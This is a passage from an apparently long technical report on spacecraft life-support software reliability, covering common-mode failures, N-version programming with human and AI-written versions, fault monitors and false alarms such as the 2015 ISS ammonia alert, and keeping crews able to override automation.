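The backup in the last row can be fairly crude and still make the craft a hundred times safer. But the calculation assumes that the backup fails independently of the primary and that something switches to it in time. The 5% is only an illustration, and designers rarely have enough data to measure the real fraction.

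### Four failures in flight or on the launch pad

*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop's study for NASA, analysed 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023. Four of them show different ways a software failure can arise.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Its two identical inertial units, which measured the rocket's motion, ran the same software, written for the earlier Ariane 4. A calculation that served no purpose after lift-off converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large to fit. Ashmore and colleagues explain that the active unit detected the overflow and shut down, as its designers intended, and that the backup had already shut down for the same reason. The flight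 computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

NASA postponed the first Space Shuttle launch on 10 April 1981 because the fifth computer, which ran separately written backup software, could not synchronise with the four primary ones. Each time the primary computers started up, there was about a 1 in 67 chance that a timing defect would put some of their processing one cycle out of step with the rest. The four primary computers matched, so comparing them did not reveal the defect, and it was exposed only by the fifth computer's different software. NASA restarted the computers and launched the Shuttle two days later.

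Boeing's Starliner capsule flew its first orbital test, without a crew, in December 2019. It read the mission time from its Atlas V rocket too early and set its own clock about 11 hours wrong. As a result, its software ran the wrong part of the flight plan, missed an engine burn and wasted so much propellant that the capsule could not reach the International Space Station. While the capsule was in orbit, engineers found another software defect that could have made the discarded service module hit it, and they corrected the software before the landing.

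On 29 July 2021, the Russian laboratory module Nauka began firing its thrusters about three hours after docking with the space station. They turned the station, with seven people aboard, through about 540 degrees while thrusters elsewhere on the station fired to counter them. Roscosmos blamed a brief software fault that had triggered a command to move away from the station. Prokop classes the event as a close call.

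### Mistakes that a second program would inherit

A second program helps only if it avoids the first one's mistake, and in several of these cases it might not have. A backup on Starliner that read the rocket's clock at the same moment would have had the same wrong time. On Nauka, a backup would have needed its own evidence that the module had docked, such as a signal from a switch in the docking port. The requirements for Ariane 5's inertial units did not include the new rocket's trajectory, so a second team working from the same requirements could also have decided that 16 bits were enough.

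Ashmore and colleagues say that writing several versions of a program cannot fix an incorrect requirement. If the requirements for the Mars craft set the upper limit for oxygen too high, even two excellent teams will write programs that allow too much. Shared data can cause the same problem, since three different programs that load the same faulty table of bed capacities will all swap the beds too late.

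Prokop's survey of 55 incidents suggests that designers should take shared defects seriously. The error began in the code or logic in 58% of the incidents, in stored data in 16%, in unexpected sensor input in 15% and in operator commands in 11%. In 40% of the incidents, the problem was missing code, usually because nobody had foreseen the situation. Only ten incidents were ordinary programming mistakes, and none came from the programming language, compiler, development tools or operating system.

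Prokop concludes that a backup gains more from independent requirements and tests than from a different software platform. The survey covers too few incidents to show that compilers and operating systems are harmless, but it suggests spending a limited budget on independent requirements and tests first.

### Wrong output is harder to catch than silence

In the survey, the software gave wrong output in 47 of the 55 incidents (85%) and stopped or lagged badly in the other eight. Prokop estimates that a restart would have fixed only four of the 55: three of those eight and one with wrong output.

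Return to the dissimilar backup that improved the odds from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2 million. Suppose it takes over only when the primary computers go silent, because a simple timer triggers the switch. If 85% of shared failures produce wrong output instead, the timer misses them:

*0.00005 × (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000043*

or about 1 in 23,000. The craft would carry the weight, cost and complexity of a backup and gain almost nothing from it.

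The true share of silent failures is probably higher than the survey's 15%. A computer that crashes, restarts and does no harm seldom gets into a collection of incidents, and Prokop included only incidents that the teams could find with credible documentation. Some of her 55 cases come from medicine and commercial computing, and several classifications are matters of judgement. Still, the failures she collected got past existing protection and caused harm or came close to it. NASA's software handbook accordingly requires designers to consider software that performs erroneously as well as software that stops.

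Prokop suggests asking about every moment of a mission, "What would the impact be if the software behaved unexpectedly at this moment?" For a carbon dioxide remover, the impact would be worst while it is connecting a bed to the vacuum of space. The craft most needs an independent check then, such as a pressure switch that closes the line whatever the computers command.

### NASA's three options

Bayt gives designers of deep-space craft three ways to deal with a common-mode software failure. The examples below apply them to the imaginary Mars craft.

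| Option | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate the failure | Whenever possible | A spring and a pressure switch close the line to vacuum if the computers leave it open |
| Recover in time | When people or automatic systems can restore the software before a catastrophe | The crew restarts the carbon dioxide remover's computers or swaps its beds by hand |
| Accept the risk | When tolerance at the level of the whole system is unreasonable, or a flight phase leaves no time to recover | A rocket-powered landing that lasts a few minutes |

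Tolerance is NASA's preferred option. It requires a redundant set of capabilities that fully controls the hazard. The set may include dissimilar software but does not have to. The backup must also be physically separate from the primary. In Bayt's example, a dissimilar backup fails if its power cable shares a conduit with the primary's cable and something cuts the conduit.

Recovery depends on the time to effect. With carbon dioxide removal stopped in the 100-cubic-metre cabin, the crew has about 19 hours before the gas reaches the emergency limit. That is enough time for a restart, but if the faulty minute count comes from a master clock that keeps running, the restarted program will read the same number and fail again. The crew therefore needs a written procedure for swapping the beds by hand, because engineers on Earth might not be able to write, test and send a corrected program within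 19 hours. A capsule's crew would have much less time. If the software opens a path to vacuum, the crew of either craft can't rely on recovery.

Bayt requires designers who accept the risk of a shared defect to give specific reasons, based on how they developed and checked the software, and to show that the craft can recover the program from any faulty state. Accepting that risk would be hard to justify for life support during a long cruise when a hand valve or a spare canister could remove much of the danger.

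### Backup software on the Shuttle and Orion

The Space Shuttle is the best-known example of dissimilar software on a crewed spacecraft. IBM wrote the primary program, and Rockwell wrote the Backup Flight System, which ran on the fifth computer. During launch and re-entry, the backup followed the same flight data as the primary computers, and an astronaut could give it control by pressing a button on the hand controller. The backup covered only launch, emergency return and landing, so it could be simpler than the primary software. The fifth computer was the same model as the other four, so the arrangement protected better against a defect in the software than against a defect in the computer's design.

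No crew engaged the backup in flight during the Shuttle's 135 missions, so it was never tested in an emergency. It is best known for the delay in 1981, which exposed a defect in the primary software but showed that a backup adds a connection that can fail. The arrangement also relied heavily on the astronauts, who had to notice that the primary software was wrong and press the button in time.

Orion's backup software is also simpler than the primary program and concentrates on what the craft needs to bring the crew home safely. In a technical bulletin, NASA likewise recommends backups that are simpler than the primary software and dissimilar to it, "especially in requirements and test". NASA also advises designers to reduce dependence on software.

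That last piece of advice suits life support particularly well. Flying a spacecraft through re-entry without a computer is extremely difficult, but a mechanical regulator can hold cabin pressure, and a fan can blow air through a canister of lithium hydroxide. Neither contains code, so neither can share a software defect with the main computers. They can still fail in other ways, such as when the regulator sticks or the lithium hydroxide is used up.

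### Do separately written programs fail separately?

For functions that need a computer, designers have long hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same requirements, and the spacecraft runs all the versions and acts on the output that most of them agree on.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs through a million more tests and compared the results with those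 of a trusted reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. One condition required a program to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second possibility. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Students at both universities made the same kinds of mistake, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with others.

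Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. They had already acknowledged in 1986 that most of their programmers had little professional experience, that the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long and that the result might not extend to other problems. They concluded only that N-version programming could be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it was useless.

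That narrower conclusion has held up well. If shared failures were ten times as common as independence predicts, as they were in this experiment, the Mars craft's backup would lower the risk from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in 2 million. The tenfold figure may not apply to flight software, but even at that rate of shared failures the backup would be worth having.

Researchers disagree about how to make the versions more different. Prokop cites a follow-up analysis of the same 27 programs, which concluded that using different programming languages would not have a major effect. Ashmore and colleagues describe a 2006 study of more than 36,000 programs from a programming website, which found that different languages made programs more diverse. The study also found that the benefit of several versions shrank as each version became more reliable. None of this evidence comes from programs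 written under the strict processes used for aircraft or spacecraft.

### When AI writes the versions

N-version programming has been rare because paying a separate team to write each version is expensive. AI coding tools can now produce dozens of versions cheaply, and two groups have tested whether those versions fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with the same specification. They used five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

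Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, and many computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs produced with several companies' tools. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs with enough failures to compare, both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

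Voting still helped, though it was much better at removing one bad program's errors than errors that several programs shared. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three from the 48 programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But more than half of all the individual failures came from one very poor program, which the other two members of a group could easily outvote. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, on an average of about 416 tests each, mainly because at least two members shared a mistake.

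Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, reached a similar result on a wider range of tasks. They gave 224 programming problems to 12 language models. Voting among five versions raised the average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the versions came from one model, the gain was under 30% of what independent failures would have given. The figures do not predict the reliability of flight software, because the problems were contest-style and the researchers left out those that nearly every model solved or failed. But they are a good reason not to treat three programs from one model as three independent designs.

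### Making the backup different where it matters

Testing alone cannot prove that two programs are independent enough to meet the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To show with 95% confidence that the Mars craft loses a function no more than once in 2 million missions, engineers would need about 6 million simulated missions without a failure, and the simulations would have to include situations that nobody had thought of.

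Designers can remove as much as possible of what the primary and backup systems share. For the carbon dioxide remover, the backup's developers could start from the hazard, carbon dioxide buildup, and build a small controller that turns on a second remover when the gas reaches 4 mmHg. They should not work from the primary program's requirements and write the same bed-swapping logic again. The controller would have its own sensor, power supply and timer, and a separate group would write its tests.

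If the minute counter then overflowed and removal stopped with the cabin at 2 mmHg, the backup would start the second remover about three hours later, some 16 hours before the cabin would reach the emergency limit. It would do this whether the main computers had stopped sending commands or were sending the wrong one. The two systems would still share the cabin's air, so neither could replace the separate airflow alarm.

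## Detecting faults without flooding the crew with false alarms

The backup controller that starts a second carbon dioxide remover at 4 mmHg uses only one sensor and one threshold, so engineers can test it thoroughly. However, a slow fault may go on for weeks before the gas reaches that level. More sensitive monitors can find the fault sooner, but they usually raise more false alarms.

### Four ways to notice a clogging filter

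On the imaginary Mars craft, dust is clogging the inlet filter of the carbon dioxide remover, and the airflow drops by 1% of its original value each day. With a clean filter, the cabin's carbon dioxide level holds steady at 2 mmHg. If removal falls in proportion to airflow, the level is 2 mmHg divided by the fraction of airflow that remains. That gives 2.2 mmHg after 10 days, 2.5 after 20 and 3 after 33.

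The simplest monitor compares a reading with a fixed limit. With the limit at 3 mmHg, the alarm sounds on day 33. This method needs no record of past faults, only a sensor and an engineer's judgement about the limit. It misses any fault that keeps the reading inside the limit, including a sensor stuck at 2 mmHg. It also doesn't adjust for circumstances. If two of the four astronauts left for the Martian surface, the other two would exhale half as much gas, so the reading would still be a normal 2 mmHg on day 50 even though the filter was half blocked.

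Comparison with a physical model takes the number of people into account. The software estimates how much gas the crew produces and works out how well the remover must be doing. On day 10 it finds

*removal rate = gas produced per hour / gas in the cabin = 0.7 / 2.22 ≈ 0.32 per hour*

A clean unit achieves 0.35, so a monitor that flags a 10% shortfall detects the clog 23 days before the fixed limit does. The method needs equations for the equipment, constants measured on the real unit, and the number of people in the cabin and how active they are. Wrong inputs cause false alarms. If the crew exhales 11% more than the value used in the model, the monitor reports a shortfall even though the filter is clean. A shortfall also doesn't identify the cause, because a weak blower or a sensor that reads too high would look the same.

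A Bayesian network helps to tell such causes apart. It is a diagram of causes and symptoms with probabilities attached to the links. Say that 60% of these shortfalls come from a clogged filter, 25% from a weak blower and 15% from a drifting sensor. The software then checks the pressure drop across the filter, which is high in 90% of clogs but in only 5% of the other cases. If it is high,

*chance of a clog = 0.60 × 0.90 / (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05) ≈ 96%*

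These probabilities have to come from failure records or expert judgement, and NASA's early estimates for some station units were wrong by a factor of more than four. A fault left out of the network, such as a cracked duct, gets no probability, so the software may identify the filter as the cause with high confidence. Designers can add an "unknown cause", but they have to guess how likely it is.

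A learned anomaly detector trains on recordings of normal operation, so engineers do not have to list the possible faults. One common type, the autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the originals. If it is trained on readings taken with a clean filter, it accurately rebuilds the usual combinations of blower current, airflow and carbon dioxide. As the filter clogs, the readings move away from those combinations, and the difference between the original and rebuilt readings grows until it passes a threshold.

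Engineers don't have to describe how the remover works, but they need recordings that cover the full range of normal conditions to train the network, and some known faults to choose the threshold. If the recordings include dirty filters, the detector can learn to treat a dirty filter as normal. Manikkan, Rhee and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian thermal digital twin for a space habitat*, warn that learned methods often struggle outside the conditions in their training data. A change in crew size could therefore set off an alarm even though nothing has broken.

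### Results from recorded data and test rigs

NASA's Inductive Monitoring System watches real station data, but from the ground. The newer systems have mostly run on recordings, simulations or laboratory equipment.

The European Space Agency (ESA) funded an Airbus team to build ORBIT-STAR, a demonstrator for Columbus, ESA's laboratory module on the space station. The project's summary, ESA's *ORBIT-STAR* (2024), describes an autoencoder that engineers developed with data from five telemetry channels, spanning more than ten years. The data contained 25 anomalies and rare events of four kinds. The team ran the detector on a laptop connected to the Columbus software test rig on the ground.

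In the tests, the detection system caught every failure that the existing fixed checks caught. It also detected larger drifts or irregular behaviour in one of two paired sensors, which the fixed checks could not. The summary describes "relatively low false alarms" when the team replayed normal historical data, but it gives no rate, so readers cannot tell from it how often the system would disturb a crew.

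The detector could miss a sensor stuck at a constant value if its working partner gave a similar reading. When paired sensors gave different readings, it usually couldn't identify the faulty one. For example, if one thermometer reads 20 °C and its partner 26 °C, a network that has learned that paired readings match might reconstruct both as 23 °C, so both sensors would look equally faulty.

A second application searched old anomaly reports and ground commands for similar cases. The team had to label the records before it worked, because the command logs did not include the reason for each command. The platform's interface could have passed commands to Columbus, but the two applications supplied warnings and information. ESA's *Using AI for more reliable space missions* (2025) credits the system with independently identifying actions to prevent further damage, which goes well beyond the results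 in the project summary. At that time, installing the platform on the real Columbus was still a proposed next step.

EDEN ISS, a greenhouse in Antarctica run by the German Aerospace Center, supplied a much larger data set. It grew vegetables in a nearly closed system from 2017 to 2021. *Unraveling Anomalies in Time* (Rewicki, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2024) analysed 97 measurements taken there every five minutes throughout 2020, using two methods that are easier to interpret than a neural network. MDI searches for periods whose readings have an unusual statistical distribution, and DAMP searches for the day that least resembles any earlier day.

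The two methods agreed on only 5.3% of the anomalies they found in single measurements. Rewicki and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other, which fits their earlier tests. But nobody had recorded which anomalies were real faults, so false detections could explain some of the disagreement. The researchers suspected that one group of detections was false because they could see nothing wrong in it.

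The methods found 1,303 anomalies in 38 temperature measurements under the greenhouse lamps, or between three and four a day. That would be too many alarms from one type of sensor. Rewicki and colleagues were looking for patterns in past data, not trying to alert anyone, and their software controlled nothing, but a live system would need a lot of filtering.

A carbon dioxide remover's readings rise and fall as its beds fill and empty, so a value that is normal at one point in the cycle may be a sign of trouble at another. *A generative machine learning framework for anomaly response in cyclical processes* (Ibrahim, Eshima and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of equipment on a deep-space habitat. A generative model learns to produce data like its training examples, so software could use one to generate the expected cycle and compare the real one with it. No deep-space habitat yet exists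 on which to run such a framework. *A Diagnostics Model for Detecting Leak Severity* applies machine learning to a narrower problem, estimating how badly a reusable carbon dioxide remover is leaking.

Manikkan and colleagues extended the physical-model approach with a digital twin, a model of a specific piece of equipment that software keeps updating from its sensors. They used a laboratory habitat at Purdue University with ten side panels around an inflated bladder. A computer simulated a protective layer of lunar soil outside the habitat, and chilled fluid in the panels reproduced the temperatures that damage to the layer would cause.

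From the temperature readings, the twin estimated when and where a simulated meteorite had struck and how much protection remained. It also forecast the temperature and how long it would take to become critical, with a range of uncertainty. These outputs are advisory. The researchers modelled the habitat with its temperature control off so that the damage would show more clearly. In an occupied habitat, a working heater could replace the lost heat and hide the same damage for some time. An earlier twin by Gratius and colleagues, which Manikkan and colleagues also describe, forecast cabin temperature after the temperature control itself failed.

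Fault detection led directly to commands in the 2018 ground test by Aaseng and colleagues. When the software found a fault that reduced the available energy, it made a new schedule and switched off less important equipment.

### Why an accurate monitor can be wrong most of the time

A monitor that is right 99,999 times in 100,000 sounds reliable enough to obey. But if it checks for a toxic gas every minute, it makes 525,600 checks a year and raises about 5.3 false alarms. If a real emergency comes once in ten years, and the monitor catches it,

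*share of alarms that are real = 0.1 / (0.1 + 5.3) ≈ 2%*

Over ten years, one such monitor would raise about 53 false alarms and one real one. Fifty of them would together raise about five false alarms a week, and the crew could learn to ignore alarms.

A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a false reading in a given minute, the chance that both do so in the same minute is 1 in 10 billion. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that each sensor catches 99% of real emergencies and that the misses are also independent.

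| What triggers the alarm | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Emergencies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5.3 a year | 2% | 99% |
| Either of two sensors | 10.5 a year | 1% | 99.99% |
| Both sensors, fully independent | One in 19,000 years | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| Both sensors, with 1% of false readings shared | One in 19 years | 65% | 98% |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because two sensors may share a circuit card or a power supply. As with redundant computers, even if only a small fraction of faults affect both units, those faults cause nearly all the remaining false alarms. Requiring both sensors to agree also stops helping if one is stuck in alarm, because the other can then trigger the alarm by itself until someone repairs the first.

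Requiring both sensors to agree raises the proportion of emergencies missed from 1% to 2%. For a gas that can kill within minutes, a designer may prefer to let one sensor trigger the first protective steps and use the second to decide what comes next. After a single alarm, the chance of a real emergency is about 2%. If the second sensor then reads clear, and any gas would have had time to reach it, the chance falls to about 1 in 5,000.

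### The ammonia alarm of January 2015

The International Space Station cools its equipment in two stages. Water inside the modules carries heat to exchangers outside the hull, where ammonia picks it up and takes it to the radiators. The ammonia is at a much higher pressure than the water, so a crack inside an exchanger could let ammonia into the water loop and from there into the cabin. *Strategies to Mitigate Ammonia Release on the International Space Station* (Macatangay, Prokhorov and Sweterlitsch, 2007) warns that a catastrophic rupture could overwhelm the air-cleaning equipment and make the station uninhabitable.

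The computers look for such a leak by monitoring the level of the accumulator, a tank that absorbs changes in the volume of the water loop. *The January 2015 Repressurization of ISS ATCS Loop B* (Ungar, Rankin and colleagues, 2015) states that the reported level in the Node 2 module's low-temperature loop jumped by 15% to 55.62% on 14 January 2015. That was high enough to trigger a toxic-atmosphere alarm. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) puts the alarm at 3:58 a.m. Houston time, while NASA's later book on station operations says it appeared on the wall display at 2:49.

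Two seconds after the alarm, three circuit cards in the computer that relayed the reading failed their self-tests. *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert* (Harding, 2015) reports that this cut off the accumulator data, so controllers could no longer see whether the level was still rising. The failed cards were also a clue that the computer itself might be at fault.

The three astronauts in the American segment put on oxygen masks, which ESA says hold a seven-minute supply. They joined three cosmonauts in the Russian segment, which has a different cooling system, and closed the hatch. Ventilation between the modules stopped. Harding lists stopping the ventilation among the crew's emergency steps, but Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026) say in *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* that software stopped it.

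Controllers in Houston shut down the suspect water loop and bypassed its heat exchanger. They also stopped the pump in ammonia loop B, one of the station's two external cooling loops, and vented nitrogen to lower the loop's pressure. With less cooling available, they had to switch off equipment in several modules.

The controllers let the astronauts back in when the cabin pressure did not rise, but sent them away again when it later rose slightly. CBS News' *Computer glitch briefly triggers fears of ISS ammonia leak* (2015) calls this rise a more convincing sign of a leak than the first reading. The station's programme manager, Mike Suffredini, said it had looked like "a no-kidding pressure increase". Engineers later concluded that the response to the alarm had caused the rise. Harding names the stopped ventilation, the equipment shutdowns and the crew's breathing apparatus as possible contributors.

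The only monitor that could have checked the American segment for ammonia while it was empty was unplugged. The astronauts had found no ammonia during their short return, but that did not rule out a slow leak because, according to Harding, the gas might take up to a day to reach measurable levels in the cabin.

The engineers therefore examined whether the readings made physical sense. Ungar and colleagues explain that such a sudden jump would mean a large leak, and a large leak would have filled the accumulator completely. The pressure in the water loop should also have jumped with the level, and it had not. (Harding, citing notes from the investigation, reports a rise of about 5 kPa at the time of the jump. Ungar and colleagues say that controllers noticed the pressure increasing only some time later.)

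Controllers switched the relay computer off and on again, and the accumulator reading returned to normal. About ten hours after the alarm, astronauts in masks re-entered the American segment, tested the air and found no ammonia. The heat exchanger had not leaked. A false reading from the computer had led to the alarm and the evacuation.

### When a false alarm deserves a response

The crew was right to leave, because each mask held seven minutes of oxygen and analysis would take hours. Leaving made sense even if the alarm was probably false. When an alarm has a 2% chance of being real, responding is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent in a real emergency is more than about 49 times the harm caused by a needless response. The 2% comes from the invented monitor, not the station's ammonia alarm, but the crew lost a day's work by evacuating, while a real leak could have killed all six people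 aboard.

The Italian astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti wrote in her logbook for ESA (2015) that an alarm one day earlier would have ruined an experiment on immune cells. Even so, losing an experiment would be better than risking exposure to ammonia.

Depressurising ammonia loop B is harder to judge. It was sensible if the leak was real, because it reduced the pressure driving ammonia into the water. But the loop was healthy, and restarting it carried its own risk. Ungar and colleagues report that the shutdown had left 18 litres of vapour in the pipes, and that liquid ammonia in some exposed pipes had cooled to about −30 °C. If that liquid had entered a heat exchanger, it could have frozen the water inside, cracked the exchanger and caused the kind of leak that the alarm had falsely indicated.

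Engineers calculated the risk of freezing in two ways. A detailed computer model put the coldest metal in the exchanger above 15 °C, and a hand calculation put it at 1.8 °C. The model had averaged the temperature over too large a section, which hid the coldest spot, but both results were above freezing. The team refilled the loop 2.8 litres at a time, waiting four hours between additions, and it was ready to restart four days after the alarm. Until then, the station had only half of its external cooling. That was enough for the critical systems, but a real fault in the remaining loop would have been far more serious than usual.

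On a Mars craft, specialists on Earth could still help with a four-day recovery, but not with the first decisions. The craft's automatic response should therefore focus on urgent, easily reversed steps, such as stopping ventilation and telling the crew to put on masks. The software should usually wait for a second kind of evidence before depressurising a cooling loop. If the readings suggest that a leak is too large to wait, it may have to depressurise the loop anyway, despite the risk of a slow recovery.

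Lopez-Francos and colleagues have built a prototype for this problem in which an AI agent, a language model that can use tools to take a series of actions, coordinates the search for evidence. In a scenario that moves the 2015 alarm to a flight to Mars, the agent asks the crew what they noticed and sends a small robot to inspect the heat exchanger. Separate, conventional software ranks the possible causes. It records a missing measurement differently from a measurement that found no ammonia, which would have mattered in 2015 because the monitor was unplugged. The crew must approve the reset of the suspect computer, and an independent measurement must show that the air is clean before they return.

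The demonstration used a real robot that moved to a mock equipment rack, but the spacecraft data were synthetic and the ammonia reading was simulated. One run worked from start to finish. Lopez-Francos and colleagues claim only that the parts work together, and they have not yet measured whether the system improves diagnosis or helps a crew.

### When automatic recovery does the damage

A false alarm becomes more dangerous when a computer responds by switching off equipment that people need. Examples include the Shuttle's rejection of healthy computers in 2008 and the oxygen generator's needless shutdowns in 2024.

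Frequent false shutdowns can also wear out the equipment they are meant to protect. If the monitor with 5.3 false alarms a year controlled the carbon dioxide remover, it would stop a healthy unit about 13 times in a 900-day mission. If each restart had a 1% chance of failing, perhaps because a valve stuck, the chance of at least one failure during the mission would be about 12%.

A shared sensor could make this much worse. If the cabin's carbon dioxide sensor fails and reads too high, the recovery software could wrongly diagnose a failure in the main remover, switch to the backup, detect no improvement and shut that down too. Both machines would still work, but nothing would be removing the gas, and the crew would have about 1.4 hours before it passed NASA's limit. Because the software relies only on the broken sensor, it could not detect that it had caused the problem.

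For the clogging filter, the safer response is to start the backup and leave the main remover running while the crew checks. This uses more power but keeps the air clean whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. The software should shut down the main unit only for a fault that makes running it dangerous, such as a valve that opens to vacuum, and should confirm that fault with the valve's position switch or a pressure sensor. A hard-wired rule could also stop the software from switching off the last working remover because of a single cabin reading.

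## Keeping the crew able to take over

Leaving the main carbon dioxide remover running while a backup starts gives the crew time to check the diagnosis. Other safeguards on the imaginary Mars craft also depend on a person, such as the hand valve on the reserve oxygen tank and the written procedure for swapping beds. NASA's rules require the crew to be able to override the automation, but a manual switch that nobody can use in time meets that requirement only formally.

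### What a working override needs

Suppose a defect makes the life-support manager put the carbon dioxide remover on standby while its display still shows "normal". Carbon dioxide would pass NASA's limit 1.4 hours later. To correct this, the crew must notice the problem, understand it, have enough time, reach the remover without going through the failed computer, and have practised doing so. If each of these five conditions were met 90% of the time, independently of the others, the override would work only 59% of the time.

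The crew can notice a false reading on the manager's display only through something the manager doesn't control, such as an alarm wired directly to the cabin sensor. A reviewer could test whether crews notice by falsifying the display during a simulation, without telling them on which day, and recording how many noticed and how long they took.

When the carbon dioxide reading rises, the crew has to work out why, because a clogged filter, a bad sensor and a wrong command need different responses. In the NASA presentation *From Space to Street*, Vera (2025) lists what flight controllers consider when they choose a response: how soon the failure will have its effect, the next worst outcome, whether several symptoms have a common cause, and which other readings confirm the diagnosis. The presentation also describes NASA's response procedures as "one failure deep", so a second fault may leave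 the crew with no procedure that fits. A reviewer can test the crew's ability to diagnose faults by stopping a simulation halfway and asking each astronaut what has failed, what the computer will do next and what reading would prove them wrong.

The time a person needs to correct a fault includes noticing and understanding it, deciding what to do, reaching the controls and acting, plus any delay before the remedy works. Reviewers should time people who have just woken up and judge by the slowest runs. If a fault must be corrected within 15 minutes, and crews take eight minutes on average but 19 in the slowest drill, the craft needs an automatic response.

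The crew needs a switch on the remover itself, with its own power supply, because a "manual" button on the manager's screen would pass the request to the defective program. The switch must also keep overriding the manager's commands, or a manager that reissues its schedule every five minutes will soon put the remover back on standby. Vera includes "autonomy inhibition", a way for the crew to hold the automation back, among the capabilities that NASA still has to develop. A reviewer can trace the wiring on drawings, but cutting power to the manager's computers and having an astronaut run the remover for a day is a stronger test.

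To check whether the crew is in practice, the reviewer should ask when each astronaut last did the task with the automation off, then test them without a refresher. On a 900-day mission, training from before launch could be more than two years old by the time someone needs it, so the craft would have to carry a simulator and the crew would need time to use it.

### How much crews rely on the ground

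Controllers in Houston do much of the monitoring and diagnosis for the space station's crew. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues report in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* that more than 80 experts monitor the station's data each day. Astronauts usually cannot see those data because NASA does not expect them to do any monitoring. Controllers sometimes operate equipment without the crew's knowledge to test a theory about a fault.

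Vera's breakdown lists more than 50 console operators covering 22 disciplines, and more than 30 engineers in the evaluation room. Four astronauts splitting those disciplines would have five or six each. The participants at one meeting about a fault had 747 years of relevant experience in total, an average of 17 years each, which implies about 44 people.

How often the crew urgently needs these experts depends on the definition. Buckland and colleagues report 1.7 significant anomalies a year that required urgent diagnosis from the ground, and three to four a year while the station was new. Wu, Parisi and colleagues, in *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations*, count 33 significant incidents between 2002 and 2019. They also cite a count of 67 high-priority anomalies between 2000 and 2018, more than 65% of which occurred by 2006. Alarms are much more common. Vera counts 660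 of the class that calls for immediate action by the crew or the ground, or about 29 a year, though most of them presumably had a known response.

At 1.7 urgent incidents a year, a three-year Mars mission would have about five, with about a 0.6% chance of having none. At the rate for a new vehicle, it would have nine to twelve. A Mars craft would contain less equipment than the station, which might lower these numbers, but it would spend most or all of its life in the period when new vehicles break down most often. NASA's risk board gives a high rating to the risk that a crew could not cope with such failures on Mars missions and on lunar missions of more than 30 days.

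Wu and colleagues classify 35 of the 362 anomalies on Apollo's 11 crewed missions as significant, or about three per flight. On Apollo 12, lightning struck the rocket 36.5 seconds after launch and again at 52 seconds. The alarms indicated a complete failure of the electrical power system, and the data reaching Houston turned to apparently random numbers. One flight controller had by chance seen the same pattern in an earlier test. He recognised a fault in the equipment that prepared sensor signals for transmission, and the crew restored the readings by switching it to its secondary power source. A crew of four is much less likely than a large team of specialists on the ground to include someone who has seen a particular fault before.

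*Space-to-Ground Communication for Columbus* examined about half a year of voice traffic for the European laboratory module. It found that 36% of the procedures studied required the crew to talk to the ground, and that better procedures and onboard systems could remove almost all of that need. But it concluded that real-time conversation can be crucial when something unplanned happens.

Even a short communication delay makes ground controllers less able to help a crew. Parisi (2024) expects a round-trip delay of 4 to 14 seconds during NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon, compared with about three seconds during Apollo. That could prevent controllers from correcting an astronaut's mistake before it has an effect. For a crew near Mars, Parisi expects controllers' advice to be up to an hour out of date.

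### Experiments on working without real-time help

In 2012, NASA's Autonomous Mission Operations project tested the effect of signal delays of 1.2 to 5 seconds, 50 seconds and 300 seconds, using a mock spacecraft called the Deep Space Habitat. Four-person crews and teams of flight controllers worked through routine tasks, equipment failures and medical emergencies. The project ran each combination of scenario and delay both with present space station practices and with the addition of text messaging, software for following procedures and better displays of faults.

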